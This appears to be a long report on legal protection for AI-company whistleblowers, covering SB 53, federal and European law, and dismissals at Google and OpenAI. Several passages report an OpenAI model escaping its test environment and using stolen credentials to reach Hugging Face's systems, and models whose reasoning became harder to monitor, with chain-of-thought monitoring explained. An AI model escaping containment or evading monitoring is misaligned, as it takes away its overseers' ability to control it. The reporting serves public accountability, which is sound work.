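SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to AI developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

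Sayidali and colleagues argue that this threshold is too high. In a recent incident they describe, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who had foreseen the break-in might not have been able to argue that it would injure 50 people or cost $1 billion. It is also unclear whether a 1% chance of a much worse event would qualify, because the law requires a "material" risk but gives no figure.

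But SB 53 also protects employees who report a breach of the law itself, which could matter more in ordinary disputes. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promised in its framework to test models in a sealed environment and then didn't, an evaluator could report the broken promise without having to show that anyone might die. An otherwise legal decision to shorten a test can therefore become a violation. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to breach.

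SB 53's definition excludes most employees at an AI company because managing critical safety risks isn't part of their job. An engineer on a product team who learned of the sealed-environment problem could probably still use section 1102.5, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a state law. It wouldn't protect the engineer for reporting a danger that was lawful. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and New York is the exception.

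SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps with the retaliation that is hardest to identify, such as a mediocre review. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and tell their directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

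Even so, SB 53 would not have prevented the most important part of OpenAI's exit terms. The law bars contracts that stop safety staff from reporting to the listed recipients, and OpenAI's release already allowed reports to government agencies. A company could still pay a former employee to promise never to criticise its safety practice in a newspaper.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has applied to Anthropic since its stock market listing, so employees who suspect the company of lying to investors can now report it with federal protection. The law can also cover reports of some security problems. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta under the act in 2025, alleging that the company had punished him for reporting serious weaknesses, which Meta denied. But an employee who thinks a model is dangerous, and that investors know about the danger, has no fraud to report.

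Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues write that this amendment also covers contractors. The draft Great American AI Act contains whistleblower protections too. Neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026.

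Under Grassley's bill, an employee would need to reasonably believe that the danger was "substantial and specific", but would not have to identify a broken law or a catastrophe. The law has protected federal government employees under the same standard for decades. The employee in the Hugging Face example would have a much better case under this standard than under SB 53's first test, though a court would still have to decide how specific a warning about a new technology must be. The bill would also prevent companies from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation claims into private arbitration.

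Staff in Europe have broader rights in some respects. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. British law protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. It also voids contract terms that prevent such reports. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some of its researchers may have more legal protection than colleagues doing the same work in California.

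### Disclosures to private evaluators and the press

The American laws in the table protect reports to the government or within the company, but not reports to private evaluators or journalists. An employee who goes to either generally has to rely on the company's permission or its reluctance to sue. This also limits how much SB 53 could help the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 over their handling of sensitive information.

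There are good reasons for the restriction. Suppose a tester finds that a model can break into hospital networks, and the company plans to release it anyway. The transcript that proves the danger also shows how to carry out the attack. Disclosing model weights, unpatched security flaws or the results of biological weapons tests can also cause harm, whatever the motive. Government agencies can usually store such material securely and punish officials who leak it. A small nonprofit evaluator may be unable to do either, and a newspaper may want to publish what it receives. If a law protected disclosures to any self-described evaluator, a rival or a foreign intelligence service might set one up to collect them. Companies could respond by showing test results to fewer staff, which would leave fewer people able to notice a problem.

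However, the permitted recipients may not be able to use the information. A state attorney general's office probably employs few people who can judge whether a test for deception was adequate, while outside evaluators often can. But if an evaluator hears only what the company has approved, an employee who knows that the account was misleading has no protected way to correct it directly.

Much of the conflict comes from treating all confidential information alike. A statement that a company cut a test from four weeks to one doesn't help an attacker, but the test transcript might. A law could do two things that SB 53 does not. It could protect the statement but restrict the transcript to secure government channels, and it could name approved evaluators and hold them to the same duties of secrecy as officials.

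The EU directive generally protects employees who go public, for example through the press, only if they have first reported to the authorities and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public sooner and still be protected if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or that the authorities would not deal with the problem. Three months is too long for an employee who objects to a model due for release next week, so their protection would depend on persuading a court that one of these exceptions applied.

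## Dismissals of researchers at Google and OpenAI

Employees who lose their jobs after raising a concern often say the concern was the reason, while the company says they broke a rule, and both can be partly right. Google had such a dispute with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, and OpenAI had one with Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and another with three safety researchers in 2026. Judging these disputes requires knowing what the employees said and to whom, what reasons each side gave, which documents are public, and how colleagues behaved afterwards.

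### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In autumn 2020 they and five co-authors submitted a paper on large language models to an academic conference. They argued that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from training data too large for anyone to check, and produce fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding.

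In November a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies in Google's AI research division, describing how the company had treated the paper and advising colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, which she said changed nothing.

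Google replied on December 2 that it could not meet Gebru's conditions and was "accepting your resignation", effective immediately. It said her employment was ending sooner than she had proposed because her email to the list was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says Google fired her.

Gebru and Google mostly agree about what the emails said, but dispute whether she resigned or was dismissed. Gebru had offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions, which it was free to do. But Google chose the date, and said it did so because of something she had written to colleagues. "Dismissal" is therefore a more accurate description than "resignation". The label probably made no difference to her unvested stock.

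Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru's team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it overlooked relevant research. Gebru's colleagues responded with figures from the review system showing that researchers had submitted nearly half of all papers with a day's notice or less. Lateness is an unconvincing reason for blocking the paper, given how Google treated others who broke the same rule, though the figures don't settle whether the paper was good enough.

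Mitchell publicly defended Gebru. According to Axios, she also used a program to search her own work messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been raising concerns about racial and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

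Google may have been right that Mitchell's handling of files broke its security rules and still have wanted her to leave because of her criticism. An employee who suspects mistreatment needs evidence, and copying it may break a security rule. The main emails in Gebru's case are public, but Google did not publish its investigation of Mitchell or a list of the files, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was.

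Almost 2,700 Google employees, about 2% of the workforce, signed a public letter supporting Gebru. At least two employees resigned over her treatment, and her manager, Samy Bengio, left in spring 2021. But people who sign a popular letter may still avoid writing a critical paper. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an additional review for research on "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the disputed paper, appeared in March 2021 with four named authors and a note that it was the work of seven, some of whom had removed their names because their employer required it. Since they were following an order, the missing names are not evidence of a chilling effect.

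### Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two were supposed to have leaked.

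Aschenbrenner gave his version on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights or research secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some members of the board. He said that the company's leaders were unhappy about this and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

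The alleged leak involved a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had shared some early ideas about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought OpenAI had already made public. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

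If that last claim is true, OpenAI would not have dismissed him for a minor offence had he not sent the memo to the board. Writing to the board was one of the safest ways to raise a concern, since the information never left the company. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he had described its security.

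Neither the memo nor the formal warning is public. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi rightly qualified the details of the firing with "at least according to Leopold". Aschenbrenner's account is more credible than a blanket denial would be, because it is specific and he admits to sharing the document. But he could be honest and still be wrong about why OpenAI fired him.

Izmailov's dismissal suggests that the memo was not the whole explanation, because he is not known to have complained to the board. Internal politics may also have played a part. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* describes one of the two as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive five months earlier. A company might dismiss someone for being on the losing side of such a dispute, whatever their views on security.

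Aschenbrenner also said that he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though close to $1 million of equity was at stake. By his account, losing the equity didn't keep him quiet, and he soon described his dismissal to a large audience.

Some former colleagues described a chilling effect at OpenAI that year. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the same agreement, said in Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of human-level AI experienced it. He linked it to the growing influence of the communications and lobbying staff over what researchers could publish. He also said his concerns about the company's culture began before November 2023. Aschenbrenner lost his job several months after that, so the dismissal may have worsened the problems but can't have started them.

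### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software look for signs of deception or a harmful plan in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The method becomes less useful if a model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preventing this. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

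Chan reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials. OpenAI then gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to internal records about the break-in. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research is an AI safety research organisation. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the access lasted six days, which critics thought too short.

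Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Outside investigators with only six days depend heavily on an insider to explain records and help find more. That person may have to decide within minutes whether an answer would reveal something the company would prefer to keep secret. A contact who tries to be helpful might disclose too much, but being stricter might slow the investigation down.

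The main dates below come from Chan; Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026); and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI reveals the Hugging Face break-in |
| Late August | METR releases a detailed report on it |
| September 1 | The Information publishes an article on security concerns about a secret technique behind Astra |
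| September 12 | Altman says OpenAI will expand outside evaluators' access |
| October 1 | The Wall Street Journal reports the three dismissals |
| October 7 | An OpenAI research leader sends staff a memo about the dispute |
| October 8 | The three researchers publish their letter and separate statements |
| October 9 | OpenAI defends the dismissals in public |

### The letter and OpenAI's explanation

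Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, keep its most advanced models monitorable, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR.

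In the letter and in posts on X, each of them also described the events behind the dismissals.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
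| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, without saying which messages were at fault, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, so she could not tell whose a message was before opening it. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", meaning that the stated reasons were a cover for the real ones.

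OpenAI's public explanation was much less specific. It said a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also called the researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), and denied dismissing them for speaking out. The research leader wrote in the October 7 memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

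The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The word "beyond" suggests this work was at least part of the problem, which fits what Korbak says he heard.

The two sides may largely agree on some facts. Wang agrees that she opened the email. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, which implies that he did share materials with outsiders. Korbak and colleagues write that they don't "believe" they went outside the mandates of their jobs, and that Korbak made "every effort" to follow the rules as they then stood. This wording leaves open whether one of them broke a rule by accident or because the rule was unclear, though OpenAI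 says the rules were clear.

The researchers deny two other accusations. They say they were not the source for The Information's article and had no motive to be, because it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for unmonitorable models. They also say OpenAI never raised with them a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. According to Nolan, Bloomberg had reported that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI could have had a real commercial secret to protect. But it is hard to argue that companies should avoid unmonitorable designs without saying something about designs.

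Korbak's messages to METR, and any written instructions he had about what to tell it, would do more to resolve the dispute than further statements. OpenAI and METR presumably both have the messages. METR declined to comment to NPR, but that is weak evidence either way, because METR needs OpenAI's permission to examine the company's systems and so has good reason to stay out of the dispute.

OpenAI's vagueness is also weak evidence of a pretext. Employers often avoid describing a former employee's misconduct because they fear a lawsuit or want to protect other people's privacy, and OpenAI could not describe a leaked secret in detail without revealing more of it. None of these reasons would prevent it from giving Korbak a private written explanation, so if his account is right, its failure to give him one is harder to excuse.

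The letter does not mention equity. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, so on the standard four-year schedule, more than half of any grant made on her return would still have been unvested when she was dismissed. If that grant was $6 million, like the imaginary researcher's, she would have forfeited at least $3.4 million at the original price. Her vested equity could also be at risk if a finding of repeated misconduct counted as "Cause" under OpenAI's 2023 rules, because the company's 2024 promise dealt with people who refused to sign an exit agreement.

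### The legal status of what the researchers shared

Before the researchers published their letter, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protected their disclosures, because these seemed to have gone to private safety organisations and not to the government or people inside the company. He thought there probably shouldn't be such a law. He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because he did not yet know what they had shared or with whom.

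Nolan agreed that the researchers would probably not legally qualify as whistleblowers. METR is a private nonprofit, and inviting it to investigate did not make it a government agency. The dismissals could also be lawful even if they were unjust, because an employer in California can normally dismiss someone for a mistaken or unfair reason unless the law specifically forbids that reason.

Whistleblower law fits Korbak's case particularly badly. He says he was doing what OpenAI had assigned him to do, and doesn't describe himself as having revealed wrongdoing against the company's wishes. If OpenAI agreed with his account, the work would need no special protection. The dispute is about how far his permission went, which whistleblower law doesn't address.

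The law might protect concerns that the three raised inside the company. Balesni says he was discussing monitorability with board members and senior executives. Although his conversations with outsiders were unprotected, he might have a claim if he also reported a danger or breach that SB 53 or another California law covers, and the report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then probably argue that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information. The three don't allege in their letter that they made such a report, and a general warning that a technical trend is dangerous might not count as one.

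The dismissed researchers could still speak to the authorities. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI the week of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. State law protects disclosures to his office, so a former employee could give it details that would be much riskier to give to METR or a newspaper.

Altman's promise could eventually mean that fewer employees have to guess what they are allowed to say. Korbak and colleagues describe the promise as a commitment to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Evaluators who can open a company's records directly have less need to ask employees for them. The company would still have to decide which records to open, but it would do so in advance and take responsibility for the decision.

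### Lawmakers' reactions

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called the dismissals "outrageous", wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", and promised to demand more information from the company. He could be right in the ordinary sense of "whistleblower", which is anyone who reports a suspected danger. But he relied on a press report that the researchers had shared information with an outside safety group, and he wrote about a week before they gave their account, when little was known about what they had shared.

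In an earlier letter, Casar complained that OpenAI had not answered questions he sent on August 10 about the Hugging Face incident, such as what happened to the data its models took. He pointed out that METR did not know whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and set a deadline of September 15.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had sent OpenAI questions on September 9 that related even more directly to the researchers' work. The office asked whether the company had assessed how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight. In such designs, a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The office also asked why OpenAI had deployed a model that the company acknowledged would be harder to monitor.

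The dismissals therefore came when Congress wanted to know more about subjects on which Korbak and Balesni were experts. The timing makes OpenAI look worse, but it fits either explanation. A company under investigation has more reason to silence inconvenient experts. It also has more reason to enforce its rules strictly, because more sensitive information is passing between more people and there are more leaks to trace. Employees who work with outside investigators are the most exposed to both risks.

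### From a dismissal to a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This could be true even if OpenAI dismissed them for a serious breach, because other employees have to judge their own risk without knowing what happened.

In the earlier worked example, a safety researcher has $3 million of unvested equity and a rival would replace 80% of it, so dismissal would cost them $600,000. Suppose a colleague of the three who were dismissed has the same equity and talks to outside evaluators as part of the job. The colleague puts their own risk of dismissal at 1% if OpenAI dismisses only people who seriously mishandle secrets, and at 10% if it punishes people for being too open with evaluators. Before the dismissals, the colleague was sure that OpenAI dismissed only people who seriously mishandled secrets, so their expected loss from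 continuing to talk to evaluators was $6,000. They now think there is a 30% chance that it punishes openness, which raises their estimated risk to 3.7% and their expected loss to $22,200, even though they still think the company probably acted properly.

A clear explanation would reduce this fear. If OpenAI told staff that the three had sent a particular kind of file to people not authorised to see it, anyone who had never done so could stop worrying. This is partly why the researchers asked for written rules on working with outside groups. OpenAI agreed to the recommendation, and the rules would be useful whoever is right about the dismissals.

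The company reasonably wants some caution. An employee who checks with a lawyer before sending an evaluator a description of a new model design may only be following the rules. The chilling effect becomes harmful when employees stop doing things the rules allow, such as telling an evaluator that a test was inadequate or objecting to a release in a meeting.

Fear among colleagues is weak evidence of the company's motive. Suppose staff become frightened after 90% of retaliatory dismissals and 70% of justified dismissals that the company doesn't explain. An observer who thought retaliation and a breach equally likely, and who then learned of the fear, should raise the probability of retaliation only from 50% to 56%.

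Evidence about how the company treated other people would be more informative. Gebru's colleagues could show that Google often accepted late papers, so its objection to hers looked selective. For the 2026 case, the relevant evidence would be how OpenAI responded when an employee outside the safety teams opened a misdirected email, or when an engineer told a business partner slightly too much. Dismissing three safety researchers would look like retaliation if such people usually received a warning, and like ordinary enforcement if they usually lost their jobs.

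According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition to pace AI development. The company is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing, which counts against the broadest accusation, that OpenAI punishes anyone who speaks up about safety. But signing a public petition reveals no secrets, and it is hard to single out one person among hundreds, so the petition doesn't show how OpenAI would treat an individual who gives an evaluator damaging details.

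There is little evidence that colleagues have become quieter. Most of it is what the three say they have heard from people still at the company, and the three have a personal interest in the dispute. Google's staff protested in large numbers after Gebru left, but protests are easier to count than conversations that never take place. METR may be the outsider best placed to notice a change at OpenAI. If employees who used to answer its questions directly began referring those questions to the legal department, METR would notice within weeks, though it might not be able to tell whether they were afraid or following a new rule.

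## Employees who resigned, signed letters or spoke anonymously

Many AI employees have spoken publicly about how their company or industry behaves without getting fired for it. If equity and career prospects strongly discourage criticism, people should speak out mostly when they risk little or when doing so protects what they own. Five episodes between 2023 and 2026 provide a rough test of this, because the people involved differed in what they could lose, whom they criticised and whether they gave their names.

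### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated him, according to Fortune (2023). They also wanted the directors to resign and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, Fox Business reported in *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, when just over 500 had signed. Altman was chief executive again within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

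The letter demanded the removal of directors whose job included overseeing safety, so it was, if anything, the opposite of a criticism of safety practice. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The letter is still a useful test of how incentives affect what employees say, because here the incentives pushed people to speak, and an employee who agreed with the board had to sign anyway or stand out.

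Staff were also about to get a chance to sell their shares in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close at the beginning of December, but a second article in Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

Threatening to quit was fairly low-risk, because other companies were offering jobs. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly promised to match the cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match staff's pay too, though employees doubted that it would match their equity, according to Best of AI, which summarised a Business Insider report. The share of forfeited equity that a new employer would replace, *r* in the decision rule for speaking, was unusually high that week. But a new employer that matched their pay would not buy the vested shares they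 were hoping to sell in December, so most staff would have been much better off if the threat worked than if they had to carry it out. A former employee reportedly called the threat a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech, which drew on the same report.

### Money, loyalty and fear of collapse

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that people inside the company heard that either Altman would return immediately with a new board or the company would be destroyed (transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). She said some wanted to save the company because they were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, while others loved their team, cared about the work or didn't want to lose their jobs.

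Toner also said that employees were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against people who criticised him. Once colleagues began calling for his return, she said, anyone who had had a bad experience with him risked making their own life miserable by objecting. Earlier in the interview, when explaining why the board dismissed Altman, she said that two executives had told the board in October 2023 about their problems with him. She said they had not felt comfortable doing so before, that they sent screenshots as evidence, and that they had since tried to play down those conversations.

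Toner had lost her board seat partly because of the letter, so she had a reason to attribute the signatures to fear rather than support for Altman. She named no one whom Altman had punished. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. He also said an outside law firm's review had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety. Taylor's percentage does not show why employees signed, since fear of refusing would likely also produce a high percentage.

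If over 95% of 770 people signed, at most 38 did not, and colleagues could easily work out who they were. Almost everyone can sign a letter even when a sizeable minority disagrees with it. Nobody knows how many employees privately agreed with the board, but if a tenth did, or 77 people, at least 39 of them must have signed anyway.

The tender offer can't explain all the signatures. OpenAI had a twelve-month vesting cliff at the time, so employees who had joined in the previous year had no vested equity from their first grant to sell. The company had been hiring quickly since it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and must have had far more than 38 such employees. Most of them signed too. Although they weren't about to be paid, they still had an interest in the company's survival, because their unvested equity would be worth little if it collapsed.

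The prospect of selling shares also explains what the staff wanted as a group better than it explains why any one person signed. Suppose an employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares that would be worthless without Altman. If one more signature raised the chance of his return by one in a thousand, signing was worth $2,000 to that employee. If refusing raised the employee's chance of dismissal after Altman's return by five percentage points, and dismissal would cost the employee $600,000, the expected cost of refusing was $30,000. For a junior employee who was the 600th to sign, fear of standing out could easily have mattered more than the sale. An executive whose signature might sway others had more reason to consider how signing would affect Altman's chance of returning.

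### Testimony from the 2026 trial

Two people who signed the letter explained their reasons under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. (The jury rejected the suit, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.)

Ilya Sutskever had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", then voted to dismiss him. He testified that he changed sides and signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The Observer reported that he called his reversal a "Hail Mary".

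He also had a great deal of money at stake. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) gives the value of his holding at the time of the trial. If he owned the same fraction of the company in 2023, it was worth roughly $700 million then. But that stake did not stop him from voting to dismiss Altman as chief executive. His estimate of the damage seems to have changed over the weekend. By then, the same action would save both the company and his fortune, and his testimony doesn't show which motivated him. He told the court that he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

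Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter only because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She testified for Musk's side more than two years later and may have remembered her motives as better than they were. Still, her account shows that someone could sign out of concern for safety rather than money, even though the letter helped remove directors who had been trying to strengthen oversight.

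Staff also had to decide quickly and with little information. The board had told almost nobody about its plans and gave few reasons afterwards. Piedmont Exedra reported that Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Someone who had heard only this version could have signed sincerely, without thinking of the tender offer.

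Fear of collapse seems the most likely shared motive, because Toner, Sutskever and Campbell all mention it in their accounts, though they disagreed about much else. The sale gave many people another reason to fear a collapse. Without the sale, a majority would probably still have signed the letter, though perhaps not 95%.

### "A Right to Warn"

Seven months later, on June 4, 2024, a much smaller group of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat printed the full text and the list of signatories.

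| | Gave their names | Stayed anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 (Google DeepMind) | 4 (all OpenAI) |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 (both OpenAI) |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed the letter by name. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The letter was addressed to all advanced AI companies, but it followed weeks of news about OpenAI's exit agreements, so Nanda was not mainly criticising his own employer.

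It is more surprising that the two former employees signed anonymously. OpenAI could no longer dismiss them, and twelve days earlier it had told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, which had been the largest financial threat. They may not have trusted that promise, or they may have worried about access to later share sales or had a new employer who disliked publicity.

The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

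1. Companies would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise such concerns with the public as well, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

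The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would leave individual employees to decide which secrets to disclose. An employee would judge whether the other processes had failed, whether the information was related to risk and how much of it the public needed. Honest employees could easily disagree about all three. Unlike the third principle, the fourth has no exception for trade secrets, and it doesn't exclude material that is dangerous in itself.

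The letter's signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to go to the public. This gives a company a reason to build a good process quickly. But the letter doesn't name anyone to decide whether a process is adequate, and a company and a worried employee are likely to disagree.

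The alternative is to leave the decision to the company, which may be hiding the problem. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a court can settle such disputes afterwards, but a court can enforce a voluntary promise only if the company writes it into a contract.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that, in response, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. Members of OpenAI's board and its safety leaders ran the committee. Neither measure gave staff the route to an independent organisation requested in the second principle. That gap still mattered in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute partly about what they had told outside groups.

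### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On September 8, 2026, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself.

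He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his first equity to vest. The length of his stay is disputed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined in July, and critics who say he stayed six weeks. If the critics are right, he was further from vesting than he said. Either way, he left with no Anthropic equity.

The size of Coxon's grant is not public. If it was $6 million over four years, like the imaginary researcher's, he would have received a first instalment worth $750,000 at the original share price after two more months of work. By his own dates, that instalment was due in early November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. He could have published the same posts after receiving the shares, and an employee who thought only of money would have waited to do so.

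Leaving early did make him more credible. He told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. People who accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger often say that such warnings make the product sound powerful, but that motive is harder to suspect in someone who has given up his shares. Forfeiting equity may therefore help someone persuade the public, which the decision rule would count as a higher B.

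Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, so he was not giving up everything. If he spent about two years and eight months there on the standard schedule, roughly two-thirds of his first grant had vested. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between the 2023 tender offer and its August 2026 buyback, in which former staff could sell. He may have been able to live on savings for years, though he has not said how much his equity is worth. This fits the idea that people can dissent more easily when they have wealth they can sell. The equity also gave him a small financial reason to go easy on OpenAI, but he did not do so. Blacklisting could not have deterred him much, since he said he was leaving the industry.

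Coxon also said less about Anthropic's practice than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He considered both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. He does not seem to have disclosed confidential test results, so his legal risk was probably much smaller than that of an employee who reveals a failed test.

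Coxon wrote that his former colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but carried on because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. His explanation did not depend mainly on money. If he is right, much of the apparent acquiescence inside the company comes from a sincere belief about rivals, and changing the vesting schedule would do little about it.

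### How colleagues and Dario Amodei responded

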